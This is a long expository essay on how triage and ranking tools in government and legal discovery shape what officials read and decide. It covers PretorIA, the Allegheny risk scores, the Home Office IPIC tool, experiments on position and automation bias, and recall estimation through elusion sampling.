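The court tightened its selection rules in 2015 after a scandal in which a magistrate allegedly accepted bribes to influence which tutelas were chosen. No software was involved, but the allegation makes sense only if the parties value selection. The chamber must now briefly state the criteria it used to select cases, such as a novel issue or an urgent need to protect a right.

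#### What PretorIA does

The court developed a tool called PretorIA with the University of Buenos Aires and Colombia's Universidad del Rosario to speed up preselection. Saavedra and Upegui describe it as it stood in December 2020, when the court expected to start using it the following year. The software extracts the text of a tutela judgment and checks it for categories that the court's staff have defined, starting with health cases. At that stage it used rules that people wrote by hand, combining keywords and sentence patterns, and no machine learning. A hypothetical rule might apply the label "treatment refused" if "medicine" and "not authorised" appear in the same sentence.

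Staff can search for judgments by label and keyword, view statistics, or open a sheet that lists the categories found in a judgment. To measure accuracy, the court's team compares the software's labels with those people gave the same judgments. It began with about 2,500 judgments and expects to label new groups from time to time.

The court says PretorIA complements the people who select cases and does not replace them. But the system's developers in Buenos Aires claimed on their website that it had suggested 32 priority cases out of 2,016 judgments in under two minutes. Saavedra and Upegui reject the claim, writing that PretorIA "no sugiere casos" (does not suggest cases), and trace the figures to an earlier trial of Prometea, an Argentine system.

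They conclude that the tool poses no tangible risk to anyone's rights, because it only organises information already in the judgments, a person still does the preselecting, and nobody has a right to selection. The last point means PretorIA can't breach such a right, but it doesn't answer the critics' complaint that a petitioner's case may depend on a step she cannot contest.

The other two points depend on how staff use the labels. If students continue to read every file they are given, a missing label does little harm. But if they begin by searching the week's 12,000 files for "treatment refused", the search won't return a judgment that describes the refusal in words no rule covers. It will have filtered the files even though PretorIA suggested nothing. Saavedra and Upegui recommend following how staff interact with the system once it is in use.

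The labels could also help petitioners. A search might find a case a tired student would have missed. The court's president at the time hoped the tool would let the court study and decide many more tutelas. Because PretorIA stores its labels in a database, the court could test whether the labels help by comparing the selected files with a hand-checked sample of the archived ones.

### Attention before judgement

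A flag can influence an official who is free to ignore it. Das and colleagues studied tools in Canada's federal register, some that help staff set priorities and others that flag anomalies. They argue that flagging systems "decide what deserves attention" but don't decide outcomes. Staff have always used rules of thumb, such as starting with the cases that look riskiest. A triage tool turns such a rule into fixed criteria and applies them before the official opens the file. Analysts still choose whether to investigate a case or dismiss the flag, but the tool has already affected which cases they consider.

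The claim fits the border agency's search tool. An unflagged traveller may pass without a second look, while a flagged one has to answer questions. The register doesn't make clear whether officers treat a flag as advice, an order to screen the traveller, or an informal hint. If a flag automatically triggers screening, the software in practice decides who gets screened, but a flag may change little if officers treat it as one hint among many.

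Das and colleagues can't tell which of these is true, because they analysed departments' written descriptions and did not observe officers at work. They show that the tools come before an official's choice and so could affect it, but not how often they do or by how much.

The study makes a similar point about tools that search and summarise documents. An officer who receives a summary spends less time interpreting the documents and more time checking the summary. She may correct every sentence in it and still not notice what it left out.

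### Steering and accident

Some of this influence is deliberate. DWP openly aims to get urgent messages to staff sooner. A ministry might instead rank objections to its own plans at the bottom of a consultation and hide its purpose. That would be close to a textbook case of Bachrach and Baratz's non-decision, since officials would be using a procedure to confine discussion to safe issues.

Other influence is accidental. Nobody at DWP seems to have intended longer waits for people who describe a crisis without the specialists' keywords. A lawyer who writes a rule for PretorIA may not think of every way a judge could describe a refused treatment. These errors don't quite fit the 1963 sense of non-decisions, because nobody is manipulating anything. The 1962 paper fits them better because it also includes barriers that people create unconsciously.

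Whether a letter goes unread because of deliberate steering or an accidental gap, the result is the same for the person who wrote it, but the cause affects who is to blame and what would put things right. Deliberate steering calls for a public argument about the criteria, and perhaps an investigation if officials concealed them. An accidental gap calls for testing, because officials can sincerely deny any bias while using a biased tool. An official who points out that nobody meant harm has answered an accusation of steering but hasn't shown that the queue is harmless.

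Such a gap may start as an accident, but once a department knows about it, as DWP does, leaving it in place is a decision about whose messages it is prepared to miss. The department may have good reasons for that decision, such as the cost of relabelling thousands of messages.

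## Whether reviewers follow the order and the flag

Even in an office that reads every document, a sorting tool could change decisions if the order or the flags affect what reviewers conclude. Defenders of the tools expect reviewers to judge each document on its merits, wherever it stood in the queue, while critics expect the ranking and flags to sway them. The evidence comes from experiments, many with students or paid volunteers, and from a few offices where researchers followed officials' decisions over several years.

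### How a tool could sway a reader

Position bias is the tendency to attend to and choose items because they are high in a list. A reader may never look at the lower items, or may look at them and still prefer the top one because she assumes it came first for a good reason.

Anchoring is the pull of a first answer on a later judgement. Suppose a reviewer would have rated a case 8 out of 20 for urgency, but sees first that the software gave it 16. She starts from 16, looks for reasons to go lower, and stops too soon. A simple way to write this is

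final rating = (1 − w) × own view + w × tool's score

where w is a number from 0 to 1 that measures the pull. If w is 0.25, she ends at 10. A civil servant who edits a language model's list of consultation themes may feel a similar pull, which blind review (review by a person who hasn't seen the tool's output) would avoid.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output against other available evidence. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, divide it into two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when a case manager skims past a message about an eviction because it isn't in red. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong output although other information contradicts it, as when a fraud analyst opens an investigation even though the claimant's file already explains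 the discrepancy. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than the person using it.

These biases are hard to distinguish from good judgment. If a score draws on records that the reviewer had no time to read, she should give it some weight, and her final rating will move towards it. High agreement between reviewers and a tool is therefore poor evidence of bias. The most useful tests use a wrong order or score and check whether reviewers notice.

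### Reversed search results

*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) reports the best-known test of this kind. Students at Cornell University searched Google for the answers to ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is, while a camera recorded their eye movements. The 29 students with usable recordings looked at the first two results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more. When they clicked on the first result, they had already looked at the second only 57% of the time. Attention dropped around the sixth or seventh result, where most students had to scroll.

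Google's first result is often the best one, so these clicks may simply have been good choices. The researchers tested this in a second round, using a server to alter the results page before students saw it. One group saw the normal order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole list reversed. None of the students suspected that the results had been altered.

Students with the reversed list looked at more results and clicked on ones further down, at an average rank of 4.03 compared with 2.66 for the normal list. They also clicked less often, 0.64 times per search instead of 0.80. So they partly noticed that the top results were poor.

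A rough calculation suggests that the students corrected for about a quarter of the reversal. Reversing a list of ten would have moved the average rank of the results they picked from 2.66 to 8.34 (11 minus 2.66) if they had picked the same results wherever these appeared, and left it at 2.66 if they had picked by position alone. The actual average was about a quarter of the way from 2.66 to 8.34. This is only a guide, because several results may have answered the same question, and just five students in the reversed group had usable recordings. People also clicked on a high result even when they had looked at a more relevant one, which poor attention can't explain. Joachims and colleagues call this "trust bias".

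A student looking for the name of a mountain can stop after finding one good answer. The experiment is therefore most relevant to reviewers who pick a few items out of many, such as the Colombian law students who preselect cases for the Constitutional Court or an official looking for quotations in consultation responses. It is less relevant to a benefits officer who has to deal with each letter.

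### Ranked job candidates

Recruiters also pick a few from many, and passing over a person matters more than passing over a web page. In *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, Fabris, Rus and colleagues asked 142 paid volunteers in Europe to choose candidates for ten jobs, from frontend developer to warehouse specialist. For each job, each volunteer saw 10 or 20 invented candidates and shortlisted one or three. Other paid volunteers had already rated how well the candidates fit the jobs, without seeing names, employers or universities.

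For some jobs, the list followed these ratings. For others, the researchers split the candidates into Europeans and non-Europeans, sorted each group by rating, and merged the two lists from the top. Each place went to a European with a probability of 80% in one version and 20% in the other.

In every condition, well under half of the choices came from the bottom half of the list. Half would have come from there if order and quality had made no difference.

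| Condition | Choices from the bottom half |
|---|---|
| Candidates of varied quality | 18% |
| Candidates of similar quality | 31% |
| Some details hidden behind a click | 22% |
| Full details on the page | 27% |
| Volunteers read that an AI had picked the list | 24% |
| No mention of AI | 25% |

The 18% reflects good judgement as well as position bias, because better candidates tended to appear higher in the list. The 31% is better evidence of position bias, because the researchers had designed all the candidates for those jobs to be about equally suitable, and volunteers still made more than two-thirds of their choices from the top half. Hiding details behind a click made volunteers less likely to explore the bottom of the list. Mentioning AI made no significant difference, so the preference for higher-placed candidates doesn't seem to depend on faith in AI.

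The two merged lists provide a better test, since the candidates were the same and only the order changed. Fabris and colleagues measured the difference between the groups as

disparity = (p_E − p_N) / larger of p_E and p_N

where p_E is a European candidate's chance of making the shortlist and p_N a non-European's. When the list favoured Europeans, the disparity was 0.22, so a non-European's chance was 22% lower. When it favoured non-Europeans, the disparity was 0.01, or almost nothing. The order clearly affected who made the shortlist, but its effect was lopsided. Moving non-Europeans to the top gave them equality with the Europeans, while moving Europeans to the top gave them a clear advantage.

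The effect also varied widely. In half of the conditions, position bias was strong and the disparities were 0.41 and 0.02. In the other half, they were 0.04 and 0.00, so the order hardly mattered.

The volunteers may never have hired anyone, and these lists favoured one group more strongly than a real system probably would. The researchers therefore also watched 12 people with recruitment experience do a shorter version of the task and interviewed them. Most read from the top down. Once they found a strong candidate, some judged the rest against that person, which looks like anchoring. Four said that neither the order nor demographic details would affect their choice. But when the researchers showed the group the two merged lists, five said that candidates at the top get a closer look because recruiters are short of time.

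Most of the 12 also thought the list was ordered by experience or by matching skills, when it was ordered by an overall rating. A recruiter who wants experience and makes this mistake may stop reading before she reaches the most experienced candidate.

### Risk scores at a child-abuse hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of suspected child neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which predicts whether a court will remove the child from home within two years. The tool bases its prediction on county records about the family, such as past reports and time in jail, and converts it into a score from 1 to 20.

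Most scores are only advice. But if the score is above 17 and the family has a child aged 16 or under, the screen shows a high-risk notice instead of a number, investigation becomes the default, and staff need a supervisor's approval to drop the report. Staff run the tool after reading the allegations and the family's history, so they have had a chance to form their own view, which should weaken any anchoring on the score.

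*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares decisions on 79,725 reports from before and after the tool was introduced. Before the tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a White child. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller, and decisions varied less from one staff member to another.

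The tool changed what staff did, perhaps for the better. Judged by later removals from home, needless investigations and missed cases both became less common for Black and White children. But the change in the racial gap was concentrated among high-scoring reports, where staff need a supervisor's permission to disagree with the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore can't separate the effect of learning that a family is high-risk from the effect of needing that permission.

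#### When the scores were wrong

A software fault in the same county gave researchers a natural version of the reversed list. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool could treat a family with a long history as if it had none. Staff saw scores that were too low or too high, usually only slightly. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen.

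Staff were less likely to follow a wrong score than a right one, even where overriding the tool required a supervisor's approval. They corrected clearly for scores that were too low, but only weakly for scores that were too high, except in the top risk band. That makes sense if staff worry more about missing an abused child than about making an unnecessary visit.

A screener who never looked at the scores would also seem good at rejecting wrong ones, because she would decide on the facts of the case. De-Arteaga and colleagues partly rule this out by showing that decisions changed markedly once the tool was in use. Staff as a group apparently used the scores without relying on them blindly, which they could do because they also had the caller's account and the county's records. They might not have caught an error that affected both the score and the records they used to check it.

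#### A weaker effect in another county

In the second 2026 study, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan examined a large county in the western United States where small teams discuss each report for about 15 minutes. From December 2021, each team's leader could see a score from 1 to 20 with a colour from green to red. Because of a technical limit, the score was available in morning meetings but not afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan used this difference to estimate the score's effect.

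The study found that the score had a small effect. Teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk reports, but it had no similar effect on high-risk ones. The effect faded over time, even though team leaders seem to have consulted the score more often. They may have learned from it, or they may have looked at it and made the same decisions as before.

The comparison is weak because the time records were unreliable, so the researchers couldn't check whether morning and afternoon teams differed before the tool arrived. Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. In the simplest analysis, use of the score is associated with an investigation rate about 6 percentage points lower, yet morning teams as a whole investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%.

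Haim and Vaithianathan also compared reports just below and just above the line between orange and red. These reports have almost the same predicted risk, so any jump in the rate of investigation at the line is probably due to the colour or the label "very high". They found a jump both in reports sent for follow-up and in formal investigations, which suggests that a flag can affect decisions apart from the information behind it. But two of the other three lines had no effect, and at the line between "very low" and "low", the higher label came with a lower rate of investigation. With so many comparisons, the jump at red could be due to chance.

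Following the score wasn't always right in this county, because the model excluded the current allegation by design. A team that read about a serious new incident had good reason to investigate a family with a score of 2. The effect may be weak partly because teams used information the model lacked.

An experiment by Grimon and Mills, which Rittenhouse and colleagues summarise, also supports this. It randomly gave child protection staff access to a risk score, and hospital admissions for child injuries fell among the families whose cases they handled with it. The results suggested that the score freed staff to concentrate on other important parts of the allegation. If so, a tool can improve decisions without staff simply following its recommendations.

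### Accept, reject or hold

The Home Office's immigration case tool, IPIC, is one of the few sorting systems whose screens and instructions outsiders can examine in detail. The department's *Returns Preparation 2 Service Reference Manual* (2023), which it released with parts blacked out, covers the version for staff who prepare people's removal from the country.

A manager chooses which people the tool includes, using filters such as age, nationality, location and the dates they must report to the authorities. The manager then picks an order of priority and assigns the results to a group of caseworkers. The software keeps adding and removing people as their records change. When a caseworker clicks "Get Next", she sees the highest-priority recommendation. The manager's settings have determined which case she sees, and because she isn't shown a list, she can't favour the cases at the top of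 it.

Managers can also keep recommendations from their staff by filtering them out or assigning them to a group with no caseworkers. Nobody will review those recommendations until a manager changes the filter or the assignment.

Before she responds to a recommendation, the caseworker must check the person's record in the tool and in the Home Office's other systems. She then has three options:

- To accept, she clicks a button and confirms that she has entered any updates in the main case system.
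- To reject, she ticks at least one reason and writes an explanation. She should also update the other systems where necessary, so that the tool doesn't recommend the same person again.
- To put the recommendation on hold, she gives a reason and an explanation. The manual allows this only for short periods, although the software sets no time limit.

Accepted recommendations stay on their tab for 5 days and rejected ones for 20. During that time staff can reopen them and change the decision.

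#### Does the design favour acceptance?

Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* argues that this design pushes officials towards accepting the tool's recommendations. They must explain a rejection in writing but not an acceptance, and they have longer to reverse a rejection. The campaign group, which has also made a legal complaint about the tool, asks what would stop an official with a heavy backlog from approving recommendations because it is less work.

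Caseworkers must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, though the extra work may be small. To accept, a caseworker must have updated the main case system, which could take longer than writing a sentence. The Home Office also collects the explanations to find faults in the rules and the data. It could keep that benefit and remove the imbalance by asking for a reason for acceptances too.

The shorter period for acceptances is harder to justify from the manual. One might expect staff to have more time to undo an acceptance, since a wrong acceptance can lead to action against somebody, while a wrong rejection may only delay action.

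According to the ICO notice, the Home Office told the Information Commissioner that it sets no targets for how many recommendations staff accept or reject, and that it encourages them to reject any that aren't appropriate. It also said that a person reviews every recommendation before a decision that would affect a migrant. The Commissioner accepted this account, citing the user guides. But he was ruling on which documents the department could withhold, and the user guides are instructions, so they don't show whether staff follow them. The department also checks a random sample once a year, which it describes as a sample of data and rules, so the checks may not reveal whether caseworkers accept recommendations too readily.

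The tool collects some of the missing evidence. Managers can see how many recommendations staff accepted, rejected or put on hold under each rule, and can download a spreadsheet showing who made each choice and the reasons they gave. The manual's examples of these reports use only dummy data.

Real acceptance rates would help, but they wouldn't settle the dispute. A rate of 50% would count strongly against the idea that staff approve everything. A rate of 95% could mean that staff approve without checking, or that the rules select suitable cases. To tell these apart, someone would have to re-examine a sample of accepted cases without seeing the recommendation, and count how many the caseworker should have rejected.

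### Advice that confirms what people think

Reviewers may follow a tool selectively. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) uses the term "selective adherence" for following advice when it matches a stereotype. In the paper's first experiment, members of the public saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Those who learned that the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who learned that it came from a human expert.

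The researchers conclude that they found no automation bias, but they tested for it by comparing two sources of advice, so people who trusted both too much would pass. Comparing people who receive a prediction with people who receive none would be more useful to anyone deciding whether to add a tool to an office that had no advice before.

A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a minority that faces negative stereotypes, and whether the prediction came from software or a person made no significant difference. This pattern did not appear in a third experiment, which tested 1,345 civil servants. It was run soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest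 that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Officials might also differ from the public even without the scandal, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Other research has found that officials follow scores and recommendations selectively, though not always along ethnic lines. In *'Just like I thought'*, Dutch police officers used a realistic imitation of a crime prediction system. They followed its recommendations when these agreed with their own professional judgement, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on American courts in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for White ones. They also cite a study of sentencing in Maryland, where clerical mistakes sometimes produced the wrong recommended sentence. Judges tended to follow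 recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences, but to discount those that were mistakenly harsh.

An official who follows only the advice she agrees with will reject many of a tool's mistakes, but also good advice that would have corrected her own. This may be why the job lists had such a lopsided effect. Volunteers who leaned towards European candidates needed little encouragement to pick one from the top of the list, but had to set that preference aside to pick a non-European ranked there.

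An overall acceptance rate can also hide selective following. Suppose officials accept 90% of fraud flags against one group and 50% of those against another, and each group receives half the flags. The overall rate is 70%, which might look like a healthy degree of independence from the tool. An office would have to break its figures down by group and compare cases of similar strength to see the problem.

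### When the order or the flag matters

The order has most influence when a reviewer has to choose a few items from many, needs an extra click to see the details and can stop when she has enough. These conditions describe shortlisting and searching better than casework. If an official has to decide every file separately, a file's place in the queue may affect how carefully she reads it, for example because she is tired by the end of the day, but none of these experiments tests that.

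Flags and scores seem to have the strongest effect when they also change the default or the effort needed to disagree. In Allegheny, the change in the racial gap came mainly from reports with high scores, which are the most likely to need a supervisor's approval to drop. Where teams could ignore the score, the effect was modest and faded. IPIC falls between the two, since a caseworker can reject a recommendation on her own authority but has to explain why. Even with a supervisor's veto, staff in Allegheny followed wrong scores less readily than right ones.

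Whether reviewers follow a tool also depends on time and independent evidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues review research in which people rely too much on tools when tasks are complex and time is short, and less so when they expect to answer for their decisions. Much of the research on automation bias concerns aircraft cockpits and medical diagnosis, where a correct answer exists and the person could in principle find it. Algorithm aversion appears more often in predictions about people's future behaviour, where every method makes mistakes.

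DWP's urgent-message flag is closer to a diagnosis, because a case manager can read the message and see whether it mentions an eviction. A wrong flag should therefore do little harm beyond the minute spent reading the message. But about five in six flagged messages aren't urgent, and staff who keep finding false alarms may start to skim them. The risk of an omission error is greater among the unflagged messages, especially if a case manager has come to assume that messages not marked in red can wait.

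Reviewers can correct a tool's errors only in the cases they see. Hotline staff in Allegheny could catch scores that were too low because they had to decide on low-scoring reports as well as high-scoring ones. If the county had used the score to choose which reports staff read, they might never have seen the reports on families whose records had wrongly turned to zeros.

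## What happens to documents below the cut-off

If an office stops reading partway down a ranked list, nobody sees the mistakes below that point. Lawyers have been trying to count such mistakes for decades. During the discovery stage of American civil cases, each side can demand documents the other holds on the matters in dispute. A company may have to search millions of emails, and its opponent has good reason to ask what the search missed.

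### What two lawyers thought they had found

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested IBM's STAIRS, a program that could search every word of a document, on just under 40,000 defence documents (about 350,000 pages) from a large corporate lawsuit. The two lawyers leading the defence wrote 51 requests for information, which two paralegals turned into searches. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents for each request. They could send the paralegals back as often as they liked, and a search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results were satisfactory.

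Blair and Maron calculated recall for 40 of the requests. It averaged 20%, and ranged from 3% to 79%. Precision averaged 79%.

To estimate recall, the researchers had to find relevant documents that the searches had missed. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so a random sample of the whole collection would have had to be enormous. Instead, they drew random samples from the parts of the collection that seemed likely to contain missed documents. The lawyers judged the samples without knowing that they weren't ordinary search results. The estimate left out any relevant documents elsewhere in the collection, so the true recall was probably even lower.

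The searches failed mainly because people had described the same thing in different words. The lawsuit involved an accident, and the paralegals searched for "accident" along with several names. People critical of what had happened called it an accident, but those who had been involved, and were perhaps to blame, tended to write about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". Some of the most useful evidence may therefore have been the hardest to find. For another request, the paralegals used three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 more that led to relevant documents.

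Long lists of results made the problem worse. A search for one common word could return more than 10,000 documents, so the paralegals narrowed it by requiring several words at once. Let s be the chance that a searcher thinks of a given word and d the chance that a relevant document contains it. If all these chances are independent, a search that requires n words has

recall = (s × d)^n

With s and d both at 0.7, a search for one word finds 49% of the relevant documents, and a search that requires five words finds less than 3%. Each added word can only remove documents from the results, but real recall should fall more slowly than these figures suggest because words on the same subject tend to occur together. Searchers can also run many searches.

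The lawyers did not notice the gap because they saw only what the searches returned, and about four-fifths of that was relevant. They could recognise an important memo, but nobody could list from memory everything that 350,000 pages ought to contain. Knowing the case better didn't clearly improve the searches. When a lawyer ran the searches for five of the requests, average recall was 15%, compared with 11% for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

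This evidence comes from one lawsuit, where searchers had to guess which words the relevant documents would contain. Better software can reduce the guessing, but a reader who sees only the selected documents still can't tell what the search missed, just as the lawyers couldn't.

### Technology-assisted review

Since then, many law firms have adopted technology-assisted review, in which software learns from lawyers' decisions about individual documents. A common version works like this:

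1. Lawyers read a first batch of documents and label each one relevant or not relevant.
2. The software trains a classifier on the labels and ranks the remaining documents.
3. Lawyers read the documents at the top of the list and label them.
4. The software adds these labels to its training data and ranks the rest again.
5. Lawyers and software repeat the last two steps until a stopping rule ends the review.

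If a lawyer marks a memo about an "unfortunate situation" as relevant, the software can move similar memos up the list, even if nobody thought to search for those words. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) calls this continuous version "TAR 2". In the older version, "TAR 1", lawyers train the model once and then apply it to the whole collection.

In 2011 Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack argued in a law journal that technology-assisted review could find more relevant documents than lawyers who read everything, and with less effort. They relied on tests with a collection of 569,034 emails, of which only 0.6% were relevant to a typical topic. Cormack and Grossman (2026) report in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* that the results ranged from 86.5% recall with 67.3% precision to 69.2% recall with 88.4% precision.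 Precision was similar to that of the 1985 searches and recall was three or four times as high, though the comparison is rough because the collections and topics were different.

#### When to stop reading

Most stopping rules aim for a target recall, such as 70%. But recall depends on the total number of relevant documents, which nobody knows until someone has read every document. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, a paper from June 2026, surveys several ways to handle this, including rules that fit a curve to the rate at which relevant documents turn up and rules that stop when a statistical test shows the target has probably been reached. Bin-Hezam (2025), in *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method*, instead trained a model to decide when to stop. The same model can work with different recall targets and give more or less weight to the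 effort of reading.

Suppose the first 800 letters in a ranked pile contain 155 urgent ones and the next 200 contain five. Staff may have found nearly all the urgent letters, but the rate would fall in the same way if the ranking had put a whole group of them near the bottom because their writers used unusual words.

Some researchers also doubt that recall is the right target. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) points out that high recall doesn't show whether the searcher's question has been answered. A medical team that has found 30 trials of a drug may learn little from the 31st. This argument works for evidence, since documents often repeat each other, but not for letters to a benefits office, where each urgent letter may come from a different person and helping the first 160 people doesn't help the next.

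### Sampling the unread pile

The documents a tool selected can't show how many it missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove this with a simple argument. Two offices could receive the same top 1,000 letters and label them identically, even though none of the 9,000 unread letters is urgent in one office and all of them are in the other. Anyone who sees only the top 1,000 has the same evidence in both offices. A guarantee that holds in both must therefore allow for 9,000 missed letters, which makes it worthless, so a useful guarantee requires someone to read some of the unread letters.

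Lawyers use an elusion test to estimate how many relevant documents a search or review has missed. Reviewers read a random sample of the documents classed as not relevant, work out what share is relevant, and multiply that share by the size of the discarded set. A federal court in Illinois described the test in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018).

In the earlier example of 10,000 letters, 40 urgent ones were among the 9,000 below the cut-off. Suppose staff open 300 of these at random. The chance that none of the 300 is urgent is

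(8,960 / 9,000) × (8,959 / 8,999) × … × (8,661 / 8,701) ≈ 26%

If 40 people whose letters fall below the cut-off need urgent help, a check of one letter in 30 will find none of them about a quarter of the time. The other results can also be misleading, because each urgent letter in the sample stands for 30 in the pile. Finding one more or one fewer changes the estimate of missed letters by 30, which is a large change compared with the 160 urgent letters staff have already found above the cut-off.

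| Urgent letters in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated number missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 36% | 30 | 84% |
| 2 | 24% | 60 | 73% |
| 3 or more | 15% | 90 or more | 64% or less |

The true recall is 80%. An office that drew one of these samples might congratulate itself or start again, depending on luck.

If the sample contains no urgent letters, staff can still work out the largest number of missed letters that is reasonably consistent with that result. They look for the share p at which a sample of 300 would come up empty only 5% of the time:

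(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

One per cent of 9,000 letters is 90, so the office can be 95% confident that it missed no more than about 90 urgent ones. If it found 160 urgent letters and missed 90, its recall is only 64%, even though a manager might report the result as "less than 1% missed". When urgent letters are rare, even a tiny share of a large pile can include many of them.

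A larger sample helps but takes more reading. To rule out ten or more missed letters with the same confidence, staff would have to open about 2,300 letters and find nothing urgent, which is more than twice what they can read in a day. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that no cleverer method can greatly reduce this work. Even if no documents were missed, the number of unread documents an auditor must check grows roughly in proportion to the size of the pile divided by the number of misses to rule out.

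They also require the office to settle on the tool before anyone looks at the sample. If staff find three missed letters and add their wording to the classifier, they need a new sample to test the improved version. The old sample would make the classifier look better than it is, because staff have already corrected the mistakes they found in it.

### A check that found nothing missing

An elusion test can also check the wrong documents. Cameron (2026), in *Gen AI TAR*, describes a study, published by the law firm Redgrave in June 2026, that compared two reviews of 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. In one, 24 people used an older kind of technology-assisted review. In the other, a lawyer used aiR, a generative AI tool made by the software company Relativity. Such tools don't need thousands of labelled examples. *Beyond the Bar*, a paper on an earlier test with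 GPT-4, explains that lawyers can prompt the model with the sort of written instructions they already give human reviewers.

The documents were hard to judge, and Keeling says in *Results Are In* that he and his colleagues at Redgrave intended them to be. A document counted as relevant only if it showed that someone had complied with, broken or recklessly disregarded American rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either review's results and marked 73 as relevant.

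| | Team of 24 | aiR |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 64% | 88% |
| Precision | 39% | 29% |
| Hours of work | 1,123 | 18 |

Before this, the team had run a standard check on the documents it had set aside. The check indicated that the team had found 100% of the relevant material, but the expert judged that it had missed more than a third.

According to Cormack and Grossman's reanalysis, the software placed about 71 of the expert's 73 relevant documents in the part of the collection that the team read. The reviewers marked about 24 of those 71 as not relevant, which left 47. Almost all the losses were therefore documents above the cut-off that people had read and rejected, which the check didn't cover. However, the team read about three-quarters of the collection, so placing most of the relevant documents above the cut-off was easy.

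Cormack and Grossman also argue that the headline comparison is unfair to the older tool. The team's 64% counts only documents that both the software and a human reviewer accepted, while aiR's 88% counts documents that the software accepted without human review. If the same reviewers make the final decision in both cases, recall is 64% for the older tool and about 60% for aiR. If the software's decisions are final, recall is 97% for the older tool and 88% for aiR. These figures don't show that the older tool was better either, because relying on it alone would mean handing over many irrelevant documents. Cormack and Grossman add that their own method, trained on 2,000 labelled documents, did about as well as aiR. They are not neutral judges of that method, but their main point about the comparison doesn't depend on it.

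#### Missed according to whom?

The expert and the team often disagreed about what was relevant. Researchers measure such agreement as

overlap = documents both marked relevant / documents at least one marked relevant

If two people each mark 100 documents and have 50 in common, the overlap is 50 / 150, or 0.33. The expert and the team had an overlap of 0.32, which is within the range of 0.16 to 0.35 that Cormack and Grossman cite from earlier comparisons of professional reviewers. When a single expert judged the same documents at different times, the overlaps were only 0.60 to 0.81. By contrast, the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study changed almost none of their judgments when they unknowingly judged the same documents again.

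The Redgrave expert's own standard also changed after the researchers showed him aiR's reasons for selecting certain documents that he had marked as not relevant. He changed his mind about ten of them. The reasons may have corrected his mistakes, but Cameron points out that they might instead have led him into a mistake, and that nobody tested whether such reasons could also persuade him to reject documents he had accepted. An office that uses language models to look for missed documents would face the same uncertainty if its reviewers saw the model's reasons first.

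Language models are reaching American courts despite these doubts. In January 2026, Winston & Strawn wrote in *Guardrails Before Greenlights* that no legal authority had declared it reasonable to use generative AI to decide which documents are relevant. By August, Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026) had reported in *When the AI Is the Reviewer* that a California court had treated generative AI like established review technology in a case against LinkedIn.

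### The Broiler Chicken protocol

A 2018 court order already contained a test that could have caught the Redgrave team's losses. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois issued it in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig*, an antitrust case over chicken, to set out how the parties had to check their searches. Grossman signed the order as special master, an expert who helps the court manage a case.

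A party that used technology-assisted review had to divide its documents into three groups and draw a random sample from each:

- 500 from the documents that the review had identified as relevant
- 500 from those that a person had read and marked as not relevant
- 2,000 from those that the software had excluded from human review

The party then mixed the 3,000 documents and removed any sign of which group each came from. A lawyer who knew the case well read them all and decided which were relevant. Blinding matters because reviewers who know that every document in a pile has already been rejected once may expect to find nothing. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* lists this expectation among the sources of bias in ordinary elusion tests.

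The results give an estimate of recall. For example, suppose a company has found 10,000 relevant documents, its reviewers have rejected 40,000, and the software has excluded 200,000.

| Group | Documents | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 10,000 | 450 of 500 | 9,000 |
| Read and rejected | 40,000 | 10 of 500 | 800 |
| Never read | 200,000 | 20 of 2,000 | 2,000 |

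recall ≈ 9,000 / (9,000 + 800 + 2,000) ≈ 76%

An elusion test on the unread documents alone would show that only 1% were relevant. Without the sample of rejected documents, estimated recall would be 82%.

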